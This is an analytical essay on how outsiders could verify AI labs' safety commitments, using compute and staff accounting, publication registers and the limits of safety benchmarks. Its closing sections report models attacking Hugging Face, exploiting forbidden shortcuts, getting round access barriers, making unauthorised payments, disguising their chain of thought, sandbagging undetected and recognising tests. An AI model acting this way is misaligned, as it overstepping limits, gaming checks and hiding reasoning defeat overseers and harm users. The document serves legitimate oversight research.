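> OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for this commitment, whoever leads the research and whichever teams do it. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's working chips could supply 100 million chip-hours a year. OpenAI will provide 20% of that amount, or 5 million chip-hours a quarter, for research on aligning superintelligence, for sixteen quarters from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027. It will convert hours on newer chips into their equivalent on the chips of July 2023. Hours count if researchers use them to study how to align or supervise systems more capable than people. Hours spent on misuse filters,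 monitoring ChatGPT, or the routine training and testing of products do not count, nor do hours available only when no other team wants the chips. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, OpenAI will publish the hours that alignment researchers requested, received and were refused, based on its computing logs. An outside auditor will compare these figures and the original total with the logs, and will publish its conclusion without needing OpenAI's approval. If an outage removes more than 10% of OpenAI's capacity, it may deliver the missing hours up to six months late. If researchers request fewer hours than they are due, OpenAI will offer the rest to outside researchers. OpenAI may revise the definition of qualifying research after giving 90 days' public notice with its reasons, but it may not reduce the hours. After any other shortfall, OpenAI will provide the missing hours, plus half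 as many again, within two quarters, and will not begin training a new flagship model until it has done so.

Under these terms, the Superalignment team would have known by the end of December 2023 whether OpenAI had met its commitment for the first quarter. The public would have known a month later, without relying on anonymous sources. Closing the team in May 2024 would not have ended the obligation, because OpenAI would have committed the hours to the research, whichever team did it.

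The figure for refused requests helps the auditor interpret a low compute total, which could mean either that the researchers had no use for more compute or that their managers turned down their requests. Managers could still discourage people from asking, so the auditor should also talk to the researchers.

OpenAI might reasonably object to parts of this. Its total capacity is a trade secret, so it could publish percentages and let only the auditor see the total. It might also want the research to grow with the company. The drafter would then replace the fixed 100 million with the capacity available in each quarter. And few companies would put nine paragraphs in an announcement. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the public statement simple and putting the exact terms in an appendix.

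The more serious drawback is that a lab facing terms like these may promise less. A smaller promise that can be checked is often still better. Researchers who know they will have 5% of a stated total every quarter can hire people and plan experiments, which they can't do with a promise of 20% at some point in the next four years. The public also gets a more accurate picture of what the lab is willing to give up.

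### Promises about research agendas and publication

A research agenda needs different wording, because a lab should be free to abandon an idea that isn't working. A weak version might read:

> We will continue to pursue ambitious research on scalable oversight and will share our plans as appropriate.

A lab could keep this promise with one researcher and one blog post. A stronger version commits the lab to doing the work and accounting for it, but leaves the results open:

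> By 31 March 2027, the head of alignment research will publish an agenda listing the problems the lab will work on over the following year, the staff and compute assigned to each, and the result that would persuade the lab to stop working on it. The lab may add or drop a project at any time if it publishes the reason within 30 days. By 31 March 2028, the lab will report what each project used and found. An outside reviewer will check the report against the project records. If the projects together received less than 80% of the compute assigned to them, the lab will add the difference to the next year's budget.

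One way to apply Karnofsky's advice is to ask the lab in advance what result would make it stop. If the lab later changes direction because of that result, the change is evidence that it has learned something.

Publication promises have a harder problem with the total. A weak version is easy to write:

> We aim to publish our safety findings where possible.

If the lab then publishes ten studies, nobody outside knows whether it carried out ten or forty, or whether the missing thirty were the embarrassing ones. Medical researchers faced the same problem with drug trials, and many journals now refuse to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before it began. A lab could do something similar:

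> The lab will enter every safety study of its own models in a register before the study begins, and publish the results within 90 days of finishing it, whether or not they are favourable. The head of safety may withhold details that would help someone cause harm or copy a valuable training method, but must publish the main finding and say that details were withheld. Outside evaluators may publish their own findings without the lab's approval, subject to the same limits. Twice a year, an outside reviewer will compare the full register with the lab's computing logs and report any study that is missing or late. The lab will not release a model while results about it are overdue.

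The clause on outside evaluators would be new for most of the industry. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Without the comparison with the computing logs, a lab could avoid publishing an unwelcome study by never registering it. The comparison will still miss some studies, because small experiments use little compute and researchers can test ideas informally before registering them. The 90 days may be too short when a lab has to fix a fault before criminals learn about it, so a drafter might allow one extension if the reviewer agrees.

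## Measuring the effort: staff, papers and compute

Anyone checking a lab's promise about safety research needs to know how much the lab does, but labs publish very little about this. Outsiders have tried to estimate it from employees' online profiles and published papers, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released a few figures on compute. Staff and compute are *input measures*, which count what a lab puts into research. Papers are an *output measure*, but people use them as a sign of effort when they can't see the inputs.

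### Counting staff

In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. The labs declined to say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The column, which Mint republished, reports that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at the four labs, or about 3.4%, worked full time on safety.

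Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. The search also covered research fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties (which reward people for reporting flaws) and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

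OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better number. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" how many people spend their working day reducing the risks of advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This objection is fair, since an engineer who trains a model to be honest may belong to a general training team and have an online profile with no mention of safety. But Anthropic could have given a better number from its own staff records, and its refusal to do so makes the objection less persuasive.

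The count could also be too high as a measure of alignment research, since a security engineer or a bug-bounty participant may do valuable work without studying how to align a model. The total of 11,000 employees is also too broad, because it includes salespeople and lawyers. If only half of them were technical staff, the safety share would double to nearly 7%. Google DeepMind alone has about 4,000 employees, and many of them work on scientific projects that have little to do with its most capable general models.

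A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He knew these people, so he could judge what they did better than is possible with software that reads LinkedIn. But outsiders can't repeat his count because it depends on that personal knowledge.

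Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of what a team achieves, because a small team with good ideas and enough compute can do more than a large one without them. About a dozen people formed the core of DeepMind's protein-folding project, which led to a Nobel Prize, and one person wrote most of Claude's constitution.

The same weaknesses apply when measuring effort by Anthropic's 2026 transfers of employees into safety and related work. If Anthropic had 119 safety staff, as Glass.ai reported, the dozens already moved and the 100 or more still moving would at least double that number. Anthropic says 119 was too low, though, so the proportional increase is probably smaller. "Related work" could also include running monitors or fixing security flaws. To show how much its research staff had grown, Anthropic would have to publish staff numbers from before and after the transfers, with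 researchers listed separately from people who run safeguards.

### Counting papers

Published research is easier to count, because anyone can download a list of it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a January blog post, covers 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from Google DeepMind's index of publications. It uses a Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. It then labels each item as safety or not and estimates how each company's safety share changed over time.

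OpenAI did much better than its reputation suggested and was improving. DeepMind was improving slightly, though much of its output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily. The author had expected to confirm a ranking common among people who work on AI safety, with Anthropic first and OpenAI and DeepMind tied behind it, but concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally.

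The count is a poor guide to how the labs divide their effort, mainly because they publish very little of the research that improves their best models. Suppose a lab runs 40 safety projects and 360 capability projects in a year, so a tenth of its projects are about safety. If it publishes 20 of each, half of its publications will be about safety. If it runs the same projects the next year but publishes 60 capability results to attract customers, that share falls to a quarter. Anthropic's decline could have happened this way, and the author accepts that its product teams may simply have become more vocal.

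The sources also differed between companies. DeepMind's index lists papers, while the other two lists contain posts that the companies chose to promote on their websites. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to general-purpose models, which lowers its safety share. Anthropic puts many of its alignment studies on a separate blog that the count appears to have missed. The method gives a short announcement the same weight as a paper that took ten people a year.

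A better count could weight each paper by its number of authors and include papers that never appeared on a company's website. That would improve the estimate of what labs publish, but not of all the research they do. Publication counts are more useful for judging openness, such as whether a lab has stopped releasing the kinds of safety findings it used to share.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most useful compute figures so far. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In a sample week from 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work.

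Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally (Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). It also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. For example, a researcher can spend a month working out how an oversight method might fail and use almost no compute, while one large training run can use more compute than a year of such work.

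News reports disagree about what a further figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* all say that safety work used 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research used 12% of the company's research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

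Soni's reading is very likely correct. Two other outlets share it, and Ghaffary's range is consistent with it, although she refers to all computing resources rather than research compute, and to monitoring rather than safety work. No other outlet shares EconoTimes's reading, which was published more than a month later.

Safety received 6% of research compute overall, so if the 12% figure for AI-driven research is right, safety's share of the remaining research must be below 6%. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of the research compute, safety would have received 4% of the rest. One possible reason for the difference is that the largest training runs, which mostly serve capability, fall outside the AI-driven category. On the 12% figure, 88% of the compute for Anthropic's AI-driven research still went to capability.

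One week is also a short sample. A lab might normally use 100 units of research compute, with 6 for safety and 47 for training its next model. If the training run ended just before the sample week and its chips sat idle, safety's share would rise from 6% to 11% (6 of the remaining 53 units), even though the lab was doing no more safety research. A figure for a whole quarter would be harder to distort, either by accident or by choosing a convenient period.

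### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's best-known recent figure is the roughly 20% that its safety monitoring adds to the compute cost of the work it covers. The company introduced this monitoring for its riskiest work in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and said it would not pass the cost on to customers (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

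The 20% figure is extra compute on top of the *inference* (the running of a trained model) that OpenAI monitors, and it varies a lot with the type of work. It can easily be mistaken for the share of compute devoted to safety, especially since OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to superalignment in 2023. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* refers to AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment, though the article corrects this straight away.

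OpenAI requires the monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and when it tests them with tools. It also monitors all use of its newer model, Astra. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for further investigation. OpenAI needed researchers to develop these methods, but running them every day is operational safety work.

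An outsider would need to know how much work the system covers to find monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute. If it covered 30 out of 100 units of compute, the monitors would add 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 106. If it covered everything, they would add 20 units, or 16.7% of the new total of 120. The share would also rise as OpenAI trained more of its most capable models, even if it did no additional safety research.

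| Figure | Work counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% | Safety work | Compute for AI research in one week |
| Anthropic's 12% | Safety work carried out by AI | Compute for AI research carried out by AI in that week |
| OpenAI's 20% | Monitoring | Inference that the monitors cover |

Nobody can use these figures to decide which company does more for safety. Anthropic's two figures leave out the compute used to serve customers, while OpenAI's includes some of it but leaves out all alignment research. Even if each company published its own number accurately every month, the two would still not be comparable.

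### How one lab could claim anything from 4% to 20%

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common way for labs to report all their compute. They want outsiders to be able to verify a slowdown in which labs move chips from capability research to other uses, but the same records could show how much goes to safety. They illustrate the report with an example lab:

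| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Research with little or no effect on capability | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

The lab could describe its commitment to safety in several ways without changing anything it does. Suppose all 4 units of non-capability research concern safety, and the lab convinces itself that a tenth of its capability research, or 6.4 units, does too. The following claims would then all be arithmetically correct.

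| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Safety research, including the relabelled tenth, as a share of research compute | 10.4 ÷ 68 | 15% |
| The same with classifiers added to both sides | 14.4 ÷ 72 | 20% |

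A press officer would choose the 20% figure, while a critic would cite 4%. Relabelling matters most because capability research is so much larger than safety research in this example. Counting a small part of it as safety research more than doubles the lab's safety share. Most disputes about a lab's figures are therefore likely to concern how to classify dual-use research.

### What to do with dual-use research

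If a lab trains a model to admit when it does not know an answer, the model becomes both easier to supervise and more useful to customers, so someone has to decide whether to count the compute as alignment research or product development.

Dean and Larsen count any research that makes models more capable as capability research, however much it also helps safety. The honesty training would count as capability research if it improved the model's performance at all. Anthropic less strictly classes work as capability research when it benefits capability and safety equally, which implies that work with a larger safety benefit counts as safety research. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, Anthropic's 6% could only stay the same or fall.

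Dean and Larsen have a good reason to be strict. A lab that has agreed to limit its capability research will be tempted to continue it under another name, and a rule that ignores good intentions makes this harder. They admit that they can't define capability research precisely, but they think the definition matters less than preventing a lab from substantially improving its models with compute it reports as non-capability work.

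Their rule works less well as a measure of safety effort. RLHF would not count, because it made models more useful as well as more obedient. A lab under pressure to raise its safety share might abandon promising alignment research because the research also improved the product. A looser rule would count too much, since almost any work that makes a model more reliable could pass as safety.

Reporting dual-use research separately would be better. In the example, the lab would report 58 units (rounded) of capability research, 6 of dual-use research and 4 of safety research. Readers could then see that safety's share of research compute is 6% on a strict definition, which excludes dual-use research, and 15% on a generous one, which includes it. The lab and its critics could agree on how to classify the other 62 units even if they still disagreed about the 6 dual-use ones.

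The lab would still have to decide what goes in the dual-use category, and outsiders would need a way to check. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. In the last example, the lab would be presenting 10.4 units as safety research, of which 6.4 were really capability research. On average, about 18 of the 30 descriptions would describe capability projects, and a knowledgeable reader would probably notice the relabelling.

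### How the compute records would work

Dean and Larsen would have each lab keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would include the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The other details depend on the job:

- For a research job, the lab would record the code and data, any agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started in turn.
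- When a customer uses a model, the lab would record which model it was, how much text it processed, and whether the results feed into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store one.
- When employees use a model internally, the lab would record much the same details, as well as any research jobs the model launched.
- For a monitor, the lab would record which job it was watching.

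The lab would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. A newer chip does more work in an hour than an older one, so a lab that gave its safety team old chips and counted every hour equally would exaggerate the team's share. Next, AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories. Finally, the lab would estimate how much compute was idle because machines were broken, kept as spares, or too new to be in use yet.

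Recording whether customer use feeds into training reveals a less obvious way that compute serves capability. A lab can learn from its conversations with customers, so some of the compute that serves them also improves its next model. In the example, this is true of only 2 of the 21 units that serve customers, but counting them raises the share of compute that serves capability from 64% to 66%.

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish the results every two weeks, with their methods, chip-conversion ratios and an estimate of the likely error. They would start by making the report part of the safety framework that California requires of large developers, and later move it to financial statements or another document where misreporting carries real legal liability. They expect a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure to check it more carefully.

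Honest employees could still produce misleading figures if everyone in the company wanted the safety number to rise. A lab could run capability research on another company's chips, which its own records would not cover, or gradually broaden its definition of safety. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that each report state that the lab is doing neither. They don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, when labs would have strong reasons to cheat, so they propose tougher auditing for that.

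### When AI systems do the research

All these measures become harder to interpret as AI does more of the research. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

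A lab's headcount doesn't show which teams these agents work for. Take a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety, and suppose that its agents do 3.1 workdays for each human one, as at OpenAI. On an average day, the lab gets 1,000 workdays from people and 3,100 from agents. If each safety researcher directs only one agent-workday, the safety team supplies 200 of the 4,100 workdays, or 5%. If each directs 6.2, the team supplies 720, or 18%. In both cases safety researchers are 10% of the staff. (An agent's workday may also be worth more or less than a person's.)

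Among other measures, Chan and colleagues propose that labs report the number of AI researchers on each team, excluding business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Personnel departments already hold most of this information. But Chan and colleagues warn against reading too much into a steady headcount. As long as some task still needs people, such as choosing the direction of research, a lab may keep or even increase its staff while AI takes over nearly everything else.

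They also suggest software that classifies what researchers do during the day, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. If people spend less time on experiments and more on review, AI has probably taken over some of the experiments. A similar record could help with Anthropic's complaint that counts miss safety work embedded in other teams, because an engineer who spends two days a week on alignment could count as 0.4 of a safety researcher. The lab would have to record the purpose of the work as well as the activity, since both safety and capability research involve writing code. Employees may reasonably dislike software that watches their screens, and a short weekly form would be less intrusive but less accurate.

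Chan and colleagues propose dividing compute into experiments, evaluation, internal use of models, customer use and several kinds of training. Internal use is the most important category to track as automation increases, because it includes the agents that write code and run experiments. A growing company will use more compute of every kind, so they suggest comparing internal use with customer use. If internal use grows much faster, the lab is probably automating more of its research.

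Another of their measures is the *capital share* of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a safety team spends $80 million on salaries and $20 million on compute, which gives a capital share of 20%. Two years later it has the same staff and salaries but spends $320 million on compute, most of it for agents. Its capital share has risen to 80% and its budget has quadrupled, but its headcount doesn't reflect either change. A higher capital share can also result from more expensive chips or wasteful experiments, so on its own it is weak evidence of automation.

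Chan and colleagues propose these measures to track automation across a whole lab. Calculating them separately for safety and capability teams would help in judging a lab's safety effort. If agents do most of the work on capability and very little on safety, a constant safety share of staff will hide a growing imbalance. Surveys asking each team how much faster AI makes its work could give an early warning, although people often misjudge this.

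### A minimum disclosure

A lab could publish one small table every quarter so that people can compare its safety effort with its rivals'. This example uses the compute figures for Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab, splits research into more categories, and adds invented figures for a technical staff of 1,000.

| Activity | Share of all compute | Technical staff, by time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 58% | 620 |
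| Dual-use research | 6% | 80 |
| Alignment research | 2% | 60 |
| Other safety research | 2% | 40 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 4% | 80 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 120 |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | Included above |
| Idle | 7% | None |

Readers could work out whichever share they cared about and compare the two columns. The 100 people in alignment and other safety research are 12.5% of the research staff but have 6% of the research compute. Each capability researcher has more than twice as much compute as each safety researcher. This might be reasonable, since some safety research needs few chips, but an outsider would see the same figures if managers were refusing a safety team's requests for compute.

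For one lab's table to mean the same as another's, every lab would have to follow the same few rules:

- The figures cover the whole quarter and all the compute the lab controls or rents, in a common unit, with the conversion ratios published.
- The lab counts people by the time they spend on each activity, and lists temporary fellows and contractors separately.
- It attributes the compute that AI agents use to the activity they are working on.
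- It describes 30 randomly chosen projects from the dual-use and safety categories.
- If it changes a definition, it publishes that quarter's figures under both the old and the new one.

The table has no line for papers, because a register of safety studies would show much more clearly what a lab finished and what it withheld.

Labs will probably object that the compute figures would help their rivals. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments could collect it confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Those totals would help governments track the pace of AI development, but they wouldn't show whether a particular lab had kept its promise. The table uses percentages, which don't reveal how much compute the lab has.

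A rival could still learn from the percentages, for example, when a lab was preparing a large training run. The lab could reduce this risk by publishing each table one quarter late. It already has most of the information needed for the tables, because companies track their compute closely to control costs and plan future work. The main extra work would be classifying the jobs, and Anthropic's figures for July suggest that a lab can already do this at least roughly.

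## Measuring whether the research is working

To know whether a lab's models are becoming safer, outsiders need an *outcome measure*, which tracks how models behave as a result of the research. They couldn't learn this from staff and compute figures, even if the lab published accurate ones every quarter. Labs publish many outcome measures, but these are harder to interpret than a headcount.

Researchers have to experiment on current models and hope that the results carry over to stronger ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an experiment on a family of models that answer questions about pictures. One fault, relying on language instead of the picture, fell from 27.5% in the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 4.7% in the version with 72 billion. Visual sycophancy, or going along with what the user says about a picture, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.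 Someone who tracked only the first fault would have expected larger models to be safer.

A good score may also mean that the model recognised the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they would in real use. Bad scores can mislead too, because a model might do things in an obvious simulation that it would never do elsewhere.

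Even when a model treats a test as real, a higher score may only show that the model is more capable.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

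Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers called anything below 40% low.

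| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
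| GCG | Resists computer-generated tricks for getting harmful answers | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on any of those by training a bigger model, then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

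The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A formula that isolates calibration had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

A lab can partly correct for capability by subtracting the gain it would have expected anyway. Suppose past models gained 8 points on an honesty test with each step up in capability. If a new model is one step more capable and scores 10 points higher, the lab can credit about 2 of those points to safety research.

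This correction can understate what earlier research achieved. If researchers invent a technique that makes models more robust as they grow, robustness will start to correlate with capability, and the correction will subtract the technique's gains. Ren and colleagues would count the technique as a success and move on to problems that growth doesn't fix. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

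### What later studies changed

Later work supports the warning, but it also shows that no list of trustworthy benchmarks can be permanent. For example, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy in Google's larger Pro models and smaller Flash models, on a scale where higher is worse. In the 2.5 generation, Pro was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71), as the 2024 correlation would suggest. In the 3.0 generation, Pro was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). Google may have changed its training, though the study could not confirm this.

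The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four tests of AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated with its general knowledge at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across twenty. Scores on two of the tests were negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64) but almost uncorrelated across eighteen (+0.02).

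The same study found that a program that answers "unsafe" to every R-Judge record would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five of 21 real models. The measure gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. Another test, AgentHarm, scores a model by how little of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that lacks the skill to finish the task can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

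Greater capability can also raise a model's safety score with little improvement in its safety awareness. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how well 18 open models plan physical tasks. From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of workable plans rose from 0.4% to 99.3%, but a measure of safety awareness rose only from 37.6% to 56.9%. The share of plans that are both safe and workable is roughly the product of the two. If safety awareness stays at 50% while the share of workable plans rises from 50% to 100%, this product doubles from 25% to 50%.

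Scores on tests of what models tend to do, as opposed to what they know, are often only weakly correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little relation between a model's general ability and its inclination towards dangerous actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, had one of the worst scores. Ren and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in 2024 but advised measuring the correlation each time instead of guessing it from the kind of test. A lab that cites a benchmark as evidence of safety should therefore publish the benchmark's correlation with capability among current models, and name the models.

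### Automated researchers and known failures

When good benchmarks exist for a failure, alignment research can make fast, measurable progress. The clearest evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known failures:

| Failure | What the model does |
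|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of a trick in its wording |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
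| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

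The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a method raised a model's score on a benchmark from 40% to 70%, it closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 53% on an ordinary average but zero on a geometric mean. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and ran audits in which another AI invented new scenarios.

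The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They contributed 30, covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

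Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their ideas' scores and use them to improve the ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some might have worked after a few adjustments. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed to it. Researchers at frontier labs might also have had better ideas than the 28 participants. The study is better evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

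The winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The capability check could easily miss these declines because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the added safety may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used audits of this kind to choose between its attempts, so the comparison probably makes its method look better than it is. The result is still impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples.

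These results are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has identified, so a lab could fix many known failures this way and still be surprised by a new one. The agents can't work on a failure without a benchmark that measures it. Some failures may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test, and others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each attempt take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

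OpenAI had such a surprise in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It built a test for the behaviour only afterwards, planting a forbidden shortcut next to hacking problems that were extremely hard or impossible. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while the next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

### When the indicators disagree

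OpenAI's documents on Astra suggest that it behaves better than Sol but that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a computer-use test in which models work with email, web browsers and sales software. The instructions and permissions are confusing, but every task has a safe solution. On this test, misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%.

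Those figures are for models without the confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to ask the user before acting. Users get this policy by default, so the results with it are more relevant to them. Those results show a smaller improvement, from 8.0% to 3.0%.

Greater capability probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Sol outscored its sibling Terra on OpenAI's test of professional medical questions but had a higher rate of misaligned outcomes (18.8% versus 13.5%). A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but OpenAI also built some tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, the agent should stop when it meets a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

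Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is harder to monitor than Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less, sometimes almost nothing, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI also asked its models to disguise their reasoning while solving problems, for example by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this.

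Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, they did better because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily, so the higher score is not very reassuring.

The loss of monitorability could explain some of the measured fall in misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but it relied on the chain of thought to decide what counted as misbehaviour. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The computer-use test should be less affected, because it counts outcomes such as a payment that nobody approved.

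Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

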